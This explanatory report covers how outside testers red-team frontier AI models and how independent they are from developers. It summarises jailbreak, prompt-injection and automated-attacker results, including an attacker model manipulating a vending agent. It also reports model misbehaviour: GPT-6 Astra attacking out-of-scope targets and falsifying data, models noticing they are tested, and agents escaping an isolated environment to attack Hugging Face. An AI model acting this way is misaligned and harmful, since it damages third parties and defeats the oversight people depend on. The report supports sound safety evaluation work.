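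OpenAI wanted each campaign to test a specific hypothesis, measure whether the safeguards were good enough, and compare the model numerically with earlier ones. The main topics were violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. The 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 through the API fit the API group. The outside teams working on prompt injection looked at ChatGPT's connections to services such as email, so they probably belonged to the in-product group.

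OpenAI did not say which group the campaign on violent attacks belonged to. It was probably part of Pre-Deployment Research, because the testers used a special interface that showed replies from two models at once.

Microsoft's team had a much broader task. Its staff and automated tools covered 18 areas of harm, from malicious code to emotional dependence on a chatbot, in almost a million adversarial conversations, and tested several checkpoints. Broad testing like this is better at finding weak spots across a model, but a narrow campaign answers a single question more clearly.

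### The attack-planning campaign

The attack-planning campaign is an example of the narrow kind. OpenAI wanted to assess how much gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, would help someone plan a violent attack. The 25 testers came from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, so they presumably knew how attackers work and which details would help them.

Each tester wrote prompts in an interface that showed replies from gpt-5-thinking and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, side by side without identifying which model wrote which. Testers asked about the security of sensitive places and people, making and using deadly weapons, and other information that an attacker might want. They often pretended to be someone in authority or to have a legitimate safety reason for asking. OpenAI encouraged them to use their own judgement and did not limit them to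 a fixed list of questions.

The testers rated replies throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end. OpenAI then normalised the ratings by conversation and by tester, presumably to keep a few long conversations or very active testers from dominating the result.

The testers judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. If this were a simple count, an interval that narrow would require about 4,500 independent comparisons, or around 180 per tester, but OpenAI did not report how many comparisons the testers made. One person's ratings are not fully independent, since a tester with a particular idea of what is dangerous will probably apply it every time. The interval may therefore understate how much the result would vary with a different group of 25 experts.

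OpenAI also reported a Cohen's h of 0.61 and called the effect large. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, and OpenAI's figure matches a comparison of the two models' win rates:

h = 2 arcsin(√0.651) − 2 arcsin(√0.349) ≈ 0.61

OpenAI's description of the effect as "large" seems generous, since the usual rule of thumb treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The calculation also makes the gap look bigger because every win for one model is a loss for the other. Comparing 65.1% with the 50% expected if testers saw no difference gives an h of about 0.31. GPT-5 still won clearly, but by a smaller margin than OpenAI's description implies.

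Hiding the models' names was a good choice because testers who knew which model was newer might have expected it to be safer or judged it more harshly. The design also required testers to compare two answers to the same question, which is easier than rating one answer on an absolute scale. Hiding the names probably did not conceal the models' identities completely, since people who spend hours with two models may learn to recognise their styles.

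The design measures which model experts think is safer, which is a rather different question from the one OpenAI started with. One model would win even if both gave useful help with an attack. An average can also hide the worst cases, since GPT-5 could win most comparisons by being slightly vaguer and lose a few by giving an attacker a crucial detail. The testers also did not compare the models with a search engine, so the win rate does not show how much help either model would add.

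OpenAI attributed the result to the amount of detail in the replies and to its new "safe-completion" training, which teaches a model to keep its answer safe, perhaps by answering only in general terms, instead of just deciding whether to refuse. Less detail is usually safer in this subject, so the testers may well have been right to prefer it, but the win rate therefore partly measures how detailed the replies were.

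The testers also recorded possible jailbreaks, how well they worked, and how useful the information would be for the attack they had in mind. These records would be more direct evidence on the original question than the win rate is. OpenAI said it used data from the campaign to improve its safeguards, but the system card gives no figures for the usefulness ratings.

The result applies only to gpt-5-thinking. ChatGPT sent most ordinary questions to a faster model, gpt-5-main, which this campaign did not compare with its own predecessor.

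### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can use previously unknown flaws to develop attacks on many well-protected real systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

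In the system card, OpenAI named five outside testers and mentioned four more organisations without naming them.

| Tester | Subject | Access or set-up | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Three sets of challenges in isolated environments | No public internet access |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, plus two versions with safeguards | Classifiers off during capability tests |
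| UK AISI | Unauthorised actions; how easily people can monitor the model | Simulated cyber tasks and AI research; separate tests of its reasoning | Limited time; some planned tests not completed |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version in six test environments | Three days, with visible reasoning for two |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Version with safeguards on | A selected set of past attacks |
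| Four unnamed organisations | Jailbreaks | Testing API that reported which safeguards had blocked a request | No access to the model's reasoning mentioned |

Irregular, a security company, tested the capability that had put Astra at the Critical level. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which involve real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

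OpenAI's own experts got a stronger result. They gave Astra a browser to attack, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no advice on how to proceed. After 29 hours, it could run its own code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

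The Critical rating therefore seems to have depended mainly on OpenAI's internal tests. Both results may be right, because Irregular used different targets and had no public internet access. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical. The company reached the more cautious conclusion. It would be more worrying if outsiders had found a dangerous capability that the company's own tests had missed.

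SecureBio had the widest range of versions of Astra, which let it study the model's abilities and safeguards separately. With only one version, it would have been much harder to tell whether a poor answer came from a lack of knowledge or from a safeguard. Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test. The version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

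UK AISI designed a new test after AI models attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a project that other people relied on. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Other AI models simulated the tools and the internet, so no real systems were at risk. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and UK AISI could not yet say how much this affected the model's behaviour.

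Limited testing time can weaken a finding, as in Apollo's tests of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples included a statement that the model was being tested. Because of this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was trustworthy.

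UK AISI also had limited time and did not complete its tests of whether people could monitor Astra during long tasks. In some simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the data UK AISI received. It warned that such gaps could make the model harder to monitor if they continued after release.

The four unnamed organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make Astra do work that OpenAI's policies were meant to block, and OpenAI then checked how much it had reduced the model's abilities. Unlike ordinary users, testers could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped an attack.

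OpenAI's own red teamers had more information, including the model's chain of thought and the internal policies behind the safeguards. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The outside testers may have found nothing because the safeguards were strong, because they tested after these fixes, or because they knew less than the staff did. OpenAI did not give enough detail about the timing to show which explanation is right.

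OpenAI said that it had worked with these organisations over several launches, so they knew its policies and could improve their attacks over time. A standing pool of individual testers should provide similar benefits. For GPT-5, 25 experts tested the model for attack planning, but OpenAI does not appear to describe a comparable group for Astra.

Individual experts helped with earlier stages of the work. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss what a Critical biological threat might look like and how to test for it. It also surveyed 14 outside experts when setting thresholds for its new biology tests. These experts influenced the hypotheses, which staff would normally form on their own, but did not attack the model.

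In August 2026, OpenAI said it would give outside testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk tests. A specialist company can probably put these controls in place, but an academic working alone might struggle to, which is a practical reason to use organisations to test a model like Astra. Individuals are still useful for many subjects. A historian testing a model for political bias, for example, would not need an isolated laboratory.

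### What developers do not disclose

OpenAI has described the professional backgrounds of some groups of testers and named many of the people and organisations that tested its models, but it does not seem to have published a record of which network members worked on which campaigns. It also has not said who makes the final choice of testers, how many people it asks, how many decline, or whether network members get priority over other experts.

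Testers may not be allowed to fill these gaps. OpenAI's 2025 post includes extracts from its contracts with third-party organisations, which treat the agreement's terms and the testers' work as confidential unless an exception applies. Network members also work under non-disclosure agreements, though the terms may differ.

Google and Anthropic disclose little about how they choose outside experts for each model. Anthropic's bounty needs less matching, since its participants all attack the same safeguards.

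There are good reasons not to publish every name. Someone who tests a model's knowledge of weapons could attract unwanted attention, and a list of testers might reveal which weaknesses a company was worried about. But a developer could publish useful information without identifying anyone. Ahmad and colleagues suggest disclosing which versions testers used and when, along with their backgrounds and areas of focus. OpenAI could add how many members of each cohort came from the network and how many were new. It has already reported something similar for the GPT-5 biologists.

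## What do outside testers find that other testing misses?

Outside testers have found faults that a developer had no test for, and faults that appeared only when a model was built into a larger product. OpenAI has described several such cases and what it did about them. It probably chose favourable examples, since a company has more reason to publicise a problem it fixed than one it missed. Automated attackers now beat people at some well-defined kinds of attack, which makes it harder to say where outside experts are still needed.

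*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises, including those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. All six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers chose the exercises from published reports and news stories, so they may not have heard of others that found nothing. Some of the exercises also used crowdworkers or AI models instead of outside experts.

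### From DALL·E to GPT-4o

In early testing of DALL·E, according to Ahmad and colleagues, testers found that "visual synonyms", pictures that suggest forbidden content without quite matching it, got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. People are well suited to finding this kind of fault because they can see that two pictures have the same meaning even when a filter treats them differently. The paper does not give figures for how well the stronger safeguards worked.

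The encoded text that GPT-4's testers noticed was a different kind of finding, since no safeguard had failed. OpenAI presumably followed up on it because models could use such text to exchange messages that people couldn't easily read.

The GPT-4o case is the best documented. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teamers with uncovering this. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that OpenAI converted many of its written tests into speech and scored only the words of the model's reply, except where it needed to assess the sound itself. Its usual tests could easily have missed the imitation, because a transcript would look normal whichever voice the model used.

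OpenAI trained GPT-4o on replies in approved voices and added a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and stops the conversation if it changes. The model could still slip into the wrong voice, but in OpenAI's internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier was cutting off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

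The testers' data also motivated several of the other tests in the system card. OpenAI did not say which, but the testers had checked whether the model would identify people from their voices. An early version correctly refused to do this 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time.

The GPT-4o testers worked in four phases, which gave OpenAI several chances to change the model between them.

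| Phase | Testers | Version | Type of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Speech and text input; single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Images added; single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates | Longer conversations, with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversations in the iPhone app, with video |

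The phases had 170 places in total, but OpenAI said there were "more than 100" testers, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

The voice problem is also the most plausible example of a fault found by members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. The testers reported expertise in 26 fields, the same 26 that OpenAI had listed in its call for network members a few months earlier. OpenAI may have reused the list on a form for all its testers, but the match is fairly good evidence that it drew on the network for GPT-4o.

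### Prompt injection in GPT-5

In a two-week prompt-injection exercise on GPT-5, OpenAI had two outside groups look for weaknesses in ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services, and in the safeguards around them. The groups reported 47 findings, and OpenAI identified ten notable issues among them. The company changed its safeguard logic and how it handled connectors before release, and planned further work on other risks.

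OpenAI did not explain what happened to the rest of the reports. Some may have been duplicates, and others may have been too minor to act on. It is also unclear how many of the ten issues OpenAI fixed before it released GPT-5.

The exercise found problems that tests of the model alone could not have found. The outside groups tested a product in which the model reads email, browses the web and passes information between services, and a weakness can lie in how those parts fit together. When Gray Swan used its automated platform to attack several models, GPT-5's reasoning version resisted better than any of the others, but a customer who saw only that result might have overestimated how well the product resisted prompt injection.

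Microsoft's much larger exercise on GPT-5 mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Microsoft found that the model resisted generic, single-message jailbreaks well, but that attacks tailored to it over a longer conversation occasionally worked. The tailored attacks took a lot of effort and generally produced content of only moderate severity. Microsoft also found that the model's responses to some people in mental or emotional distress could be improved, which OpenAI had already seen when testing earlier models. Confirmation from a second team is useful, but it is weaker evidence that outside testers find problems internal testers miss.

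### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI's April 2026 reports on GPT-5.5 contain two results that seem hard to reconcile. After OpenAI's own campaigns with expert red teamers, the final version blocked every high-severity jailbreak the company had verified. But a universal jailbreak UK AISI had developed in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

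Both results can be true, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's test. OpenAI's campaigns then helped confirm that later versions better resisted jailbreak methods testers had already used. The claim that the final version blocked all verified jailbreaks is therefore mainly about known attacks. It shows that OpenAI followed up on what its testers found, but gives little idea of how many attacks they missed.

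If new testers had made 300 independent attempts against the final version and all had failed, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. (The usual approximation for this upper limit, after zero successes in *n* attempts, is 3/*n*.) That limit would apply only to attackers like those testers. OpenAI did not report how many new attempts its testers made on the final version, or how many jailbreaks they had found and verified, so outsiders cannot make a similar calculation.

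UK AISI's success does not show that OpenAI's campaigns were poor. OpenAI's testers may have found universal jailbreaks too, perhaps just as quickly, and OpenAI could still have reported that the final version blocked them. UK AISI may also have tested a weaker version of the safeguards. We know about the six hours only from OpenAI's account, which doesn't say how much UK AISI knew about the safeguards when it started.

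The more serious gap is that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI may well have tested them against the institute's jailbreak, but it does not report doing so in its system card. Readers have only a general statement about the company's campaigns, which may or may not have included that jailbreak.

The result was somewhat clearer in the biology campaigns, where experts who kept trying could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This suggests that the model's trained refusals are not enough against a skilled and persistent attacker, and that much of the protection depends on the classifier. A benchmark that tested only the model would not have measured how well the classifier worked, and the model's weakness might not have shown up in a test of the finished product alone.

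### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar testing of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions before and after release and found a range of vulnerabilities. Anthropic patched some of them. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it judged that the attack had exposed a whole class of weakness and a patch would not be enough.

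Anthropic's redesign was probably the most consequential response to a tester's finding in any of these cases. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak by adding examples of it to a classifier's training data, but attackers may then find a variation that works. Anthropic did not publish before-and-after figures, so it is hard to know how much the redesign helped.

Anthropic concluded that bug bounties produce many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at uncovering complex and subtle attacks. It also said that long collaborations, in which testers learn how a system works, led to more complex findings. During critical periods, it was in touch with the government teams every day.

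These conclusions are plausible, but the comparison isn't a fair test of skill. Anthropic gave the government testers versions with no protection, versions with full safeguards, and details of known vulnerabilities. They could also see the classifiers' scores for their attempts. Bounty participants usually get much less access and information. The gap might be considerably smaller if they had the same access and daily contact with Anthropic's engineers.

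### People and automated attackers

One comparison of human and automated testers comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, an automated attacker it announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding it for making them fail and rewarding them for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

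It then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt injection. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in a fixed set of scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. They used an internal copy of a test arena that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

A gap this large is probably not due to chance, but it may not be a fair measure of human skill. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who the human testers were, how long they worked, or how many attempts either side made. A machine that can make thousands of attempts has an advantage when the score is the number of scenarios beaten at least once. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself, on a model several releases old.

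Prompt injection suits an automated attacker particularly well. In each of GPT-Red's training scenarios, OpenAI specified what the attacker could control and what would count as success, so it was immediately clear whether an attack had worked. Success is harder to define for a biased legal answer or a misleading medical one, and somebody has to read the answer to judge how bad it is. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was an even harder case, because nobody had listed it as a failure to look for.

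Still, GPT-Red weakens the claim that only people find new kinds of attack. In 2024, OpenAI said automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since trained its models to resist this class of attack, which worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

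GPT-Red has also attacked a working product, a vending machine run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of its announcement. Outside groups had found system-level faults of this kind in GPT-5's connectors, so people may not keep their advantage there for long, although they still chose the target and the three goals for GPT-Red.

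Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-Red had also generated attacks for the model's training, and a model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming equally resistant to others. OpenAI's announcement does not include a human success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have been a better test of how far the improvement carries over. OpenAI said it would continue to use human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

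Combining human and automated testing may work better than either alone. The government testers who worked with Anthropic built a system that automatically improved attacks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Microsoft also combined manual and automated testing of GPT-5, but OpenAI's summary does not separate the manual findings from the automated ones.

### Narrower questions for experts

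Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to free human testers for the most valuable work. At OpenAI, that work seems to have become answering more specific questions, at least in biology and cybersecurity. In 2024, OpenAI asked GPT-4o's testers to explore the model's abilities and look for new risks. They covered subjects including copyright, emotional attachment to the model, election misinformation and scientific knowledge. By GPT-5, OpenAI was running campaigns around specific hypotheses, such as the one on violent attack planning.

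The GPT-5.5 campaigns were narrower still. Testers used selected prompts and grading rubrics to check whether the model would cross particular policy boundaries. Members of OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council advised the company on where the safeguards might block legitimate security work, rather than attacking the model. They thought that many authorised tasks, such as checking that a patch works, should remain available in suitable settings, while OpenAI should reserve some of the more sensitive ones for verified defenders. A jailbreak contest would not produce this useful kind of finding, because contestants earn nothing for showing that a safeguard is too strict.

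The drawback of narrower campaigns is that testers are less likely to find something nobody expected. Feffer and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their six cases. Open-ended instructions avoid steering testers towards the developer's existing concerns, but they can produce findings with little relevance to how people will use the model. They also don't guarantee variety. When crowdworkers had limited time, some kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to elicit.

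The trend may also be less general than OpenAI's recent reports suggest. Microsoft's exercise on GPT-5 was broad, and OpenAI may be running exploratory campaigns that it considers less important to publish. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* argues that AI red teaming is too narrow in any case, because red teaming began as a way to question whether a whole plan was sound and AI developers have reduced it to a search for technical vulnerabilities in models. The GPT-5 connector exercise is a partial exception, since the testers looked at a product and not only at a model. But the exercise was still based on the assumption that ChatGPT should have access to people's email.

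### Limits of the method

Findings go out of date quickly. Outside testing of GPT-4o's API was still under way when OpenAI published the system card, so the published results were incomplete. A developer would learn little about GPT-5.6 Sol from the attacks that an early GPT-Red found against GPT-5.1. Repeatable tests also become less useful over time. According to OpenAI, its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by 2026.

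Campaigns are also expensive, but their full cost is hard to determine. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied came with a complete account of its cost. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. Without these figures, it is hard to judge whether 20 hours of a biologist's time would be better used for jailbreaking, writing a benchmark, or grading automatically collected answers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run this kind of red teaming at scale. Independent groups may have trouble reproducing it for the same reason.

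Testers also need to know more as the models improve. SecureBio tested a late version of GPT-5.5 on fixed sets of questions about advanced biology, and the model scored higher than any of the human experts. A biologist might therefore struggle to spot a subtle mistake in its answers, or to judge how dangerous a correct one was. People still did better at some practical work. When OpenAI asked models to find errors in published laboratory protocols, every model, including GPT-5.5, scored below the 54% that a group of scientists achieved together. Specialists with hands-on experience may remain useful testers for longer than those who mainly know the literature.

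It is especially hard to tell how much a standing pool of testers adds. Ahmad and colleagues do not compare the network with testers recruited for a single launch. Feffer and colleagues divide red teams into handpicked experts, crowdworkers and AI models, without separating standing pools of experts from temporary ones. Anthropic praises long collaborations, which is encouraging, but its government partners also had unusual access, expertise and support.

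Half of the biologists who looked for GPT-5 jailbreaks through the API were experienced testers of OpenAI's earlier models, so OpenAI could have roughly compared them with the other half. It does not appear to have published separate results. The groups were small and differed in expertise as well as experience, so the comparison would have been only suggestive.

### The "security theatre" criticism

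Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They object partly because the term is vague. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the results. The researchers also surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks and found widely different methods under the same name.

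They also found that all six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Developers instead proposed or adopted various fixes, often without publishing enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published after only half of the exercises. After one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks its crowdworkers had written.

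The absence of a cancelled release is not very strong evidence that outside testing is for show. Testing before release is largely meant to find problems in time to fix them, and a developer that fixes them has no reason to cancel. Outside testing can also change the terms of a release, as it did with DALL·E 2. The lack of detail about fixes is better evidence that the testing is for show, and the GPT-5.5 case suggests this criticism still has some force.

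Ahmad and colleagues largely accept the criticism. Citing Feffer and colleagues, they write that red teaming "is not a panacea". They describe external red teaming as one tool among several, alongside automated attacks, benchmarks, third-party assessments and research on AI's effects. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), practitioners at Microsoft also acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works.

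This answers the criticism that developers treat red teaming as a cure-all, but not the criticism that it reassures people more than it informs them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers answer questions about each exercise, such as who took part, what resources they had, what level of risk would be acceptable, and how the developer will check its fixes. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes what its campaigns tested and reports that the final safeguards held, but it says little about who took part or what resources they had.

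Ahmad and colleagues go further than OpenAI's system cards, writing that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. Such thresholds would make it much clearer what should happen after a finding. If, for example, a regulator had decided in advance that a universal jailbreak developed in under ten hours was unacceptable, UK AISI's result would have required OpenAI to show that its fix worked before releasing GPT-5.5.

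## Can testers chosen by the developer provide independent scrutiny?

Testers chosen by a developer can give it an honest view of its model, but they are much less able to give the public an independent one, because the developer usually decides what they test and can restrict what they publish. Specialist organisations have more freedom than individual members of a pool, and in the autumn of 2026 a few agreed to put staff inside the companies. But even these evaluators work on terms they had to negotiate with the developer.

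### The case for chosen testers

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest when they help judge risk. This is most convincing when the alternative is no outsiders at all. A company's own red teamers work for an employer that wants to release the model, and a bad result might delay a friend's project. A chemist who spends 20 hours on the model and then goes back to a university has much less at stake. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI said that third-party assessors also protect it against "self-confirmation". Individual testers should do the same, at least if they are free to choose what they try.

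Payment is probably a smaller problem than it seems, because what OpenAI pays network members and third-party assessors does not depend on their results.

Independence matters far more when testers find nothing than when they find a flaw. If someone gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it makes little difference who chose that person, because the company can repeat the prompt and read the answer. Finding nothing could mean that the safeguards are strong, but it could also mean that the testers were badly chosen or the campaign was too short. Outsiders can't tell which unless they know who tested the model and under what conditions.

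In 2023, OpenAI called its red teaming network a complement to third-party audits, which implies that someone else should do the auditing.

### What the developer controls

OpenAI makes most of the decisions that affect what its testers find. It selects the network's members, chooses which of them to call, sets the scope of the campaign, and decides which version of the model they see and when. It has ordinary reasons for all of this, such as security and matching expertise to the product. But a company that wanted to avoid bad news could use the same powers to do so without lying to anyone, for example by inviting testers so late that they had time only for familiar attacks.

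Members also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, since it decides whether to call on them again. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI dropping a network member for criticising it, but such a case would be hard to spot because OpenAI never meant to use most members on any given project.

The developer's control over publication is better documented. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require an outside organisation to get written approval before publishing research from its work. Findings are confidential if they come from a model version that is not publicly available at the time of publication. Testers often work on checkpoints that OpenAI never releases, so an evaluator who found a serious fault in one would need OpenAI's permission to describe it, even after the finished model came out. A less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial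 work on publicly available versions without approval, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. The fact check seems more open to abuse, because a company and a tester may disagree about what a result means. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular were all published after such a review, so OpenAI does approve detailed publications, but outsiders cannot see how the drafts differed from the published reports.

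These terms apply to organisations, and those for individual network members may be stricter or looser. Several GPT-4 testers spoke publicly about their work before the network existed, but members have published little since.

### What third-party evaluators add

A third-party evaluator uses its own methods and has a reputation to defend. If METR declared a model safe and was badly wrong, people would trust its next report less. A network member who is listed in a system card with 100 others, and who did not write the card's conclusions, risks much less.

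Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022 (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). It grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that assessed GPT-4. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to and free use of their models (METR, *Featured Research*).

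In May 2026, METR publicly disagreed with an Anthropic risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with the help of non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was a judgement about Anthropic's reasoning and did not necessarily mean that METR thought the risk was high. Red teamers in a pool could rarely make such a judgement, because they usually see the model and not the company's case for its safety.

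METR has also avoided the problem of timing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed companies instead of a particular model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not a launch was imminent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies still approved which non-public information it could disclose.

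Like individual testers, third-party evaluators need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, they sign non-disclosure agreements, and the developer can choose someone else next time. They may also test a different version from the one released. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center would have to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risks. Access was better for o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch.

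Evaluators also need some privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines what both sides need to keep secret and how cryptography or special hardware could help. A developer that sees an evaluator's questions could train a later model on them, perhaps by accident, which would make them a poor test of that model. OpenAI says it can avoid retaining evaluators' data where needed. A red teamer in a pool could hardly ask for the same privacy, because the developer is paying to see the prompts.

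There are also few organisations with the necessary skills. Barnes said that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers even though it had raised money, according to Business Standard. A pool of individuals is useful partly because METR could not staff assessments in medicine, election law and child safety as well as in its specialty, the risks from autonomous AI.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

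In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how well a company monitors the models it uses internally. Someone who tests only the finished model learns little about its development or the company's monitoring. This is a strong argument against relying on a red-teaming network, because OpenAI would normally give the network's members a model to attack but no view of its internal monitoring.

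METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack. The team had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered much less reliable than human researchers. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), a summary of Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same, which is reassuring, but changing tone and emphasis goes beyond protecting secrets or correcting facts.

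In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express and based on unnamed sources, reported that in the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. They feared that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work.

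Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it let evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

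In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access and wrote that evaluators should neither depend on the company they evaluate nor hold equity in it. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

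Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, which puts them in a similar position to the organisations in OpenAI's contract excerpts. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A new evaluator would need to win Anthropic's trust to gain more freedom, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict with the company early on.

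METR published the first result of its access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

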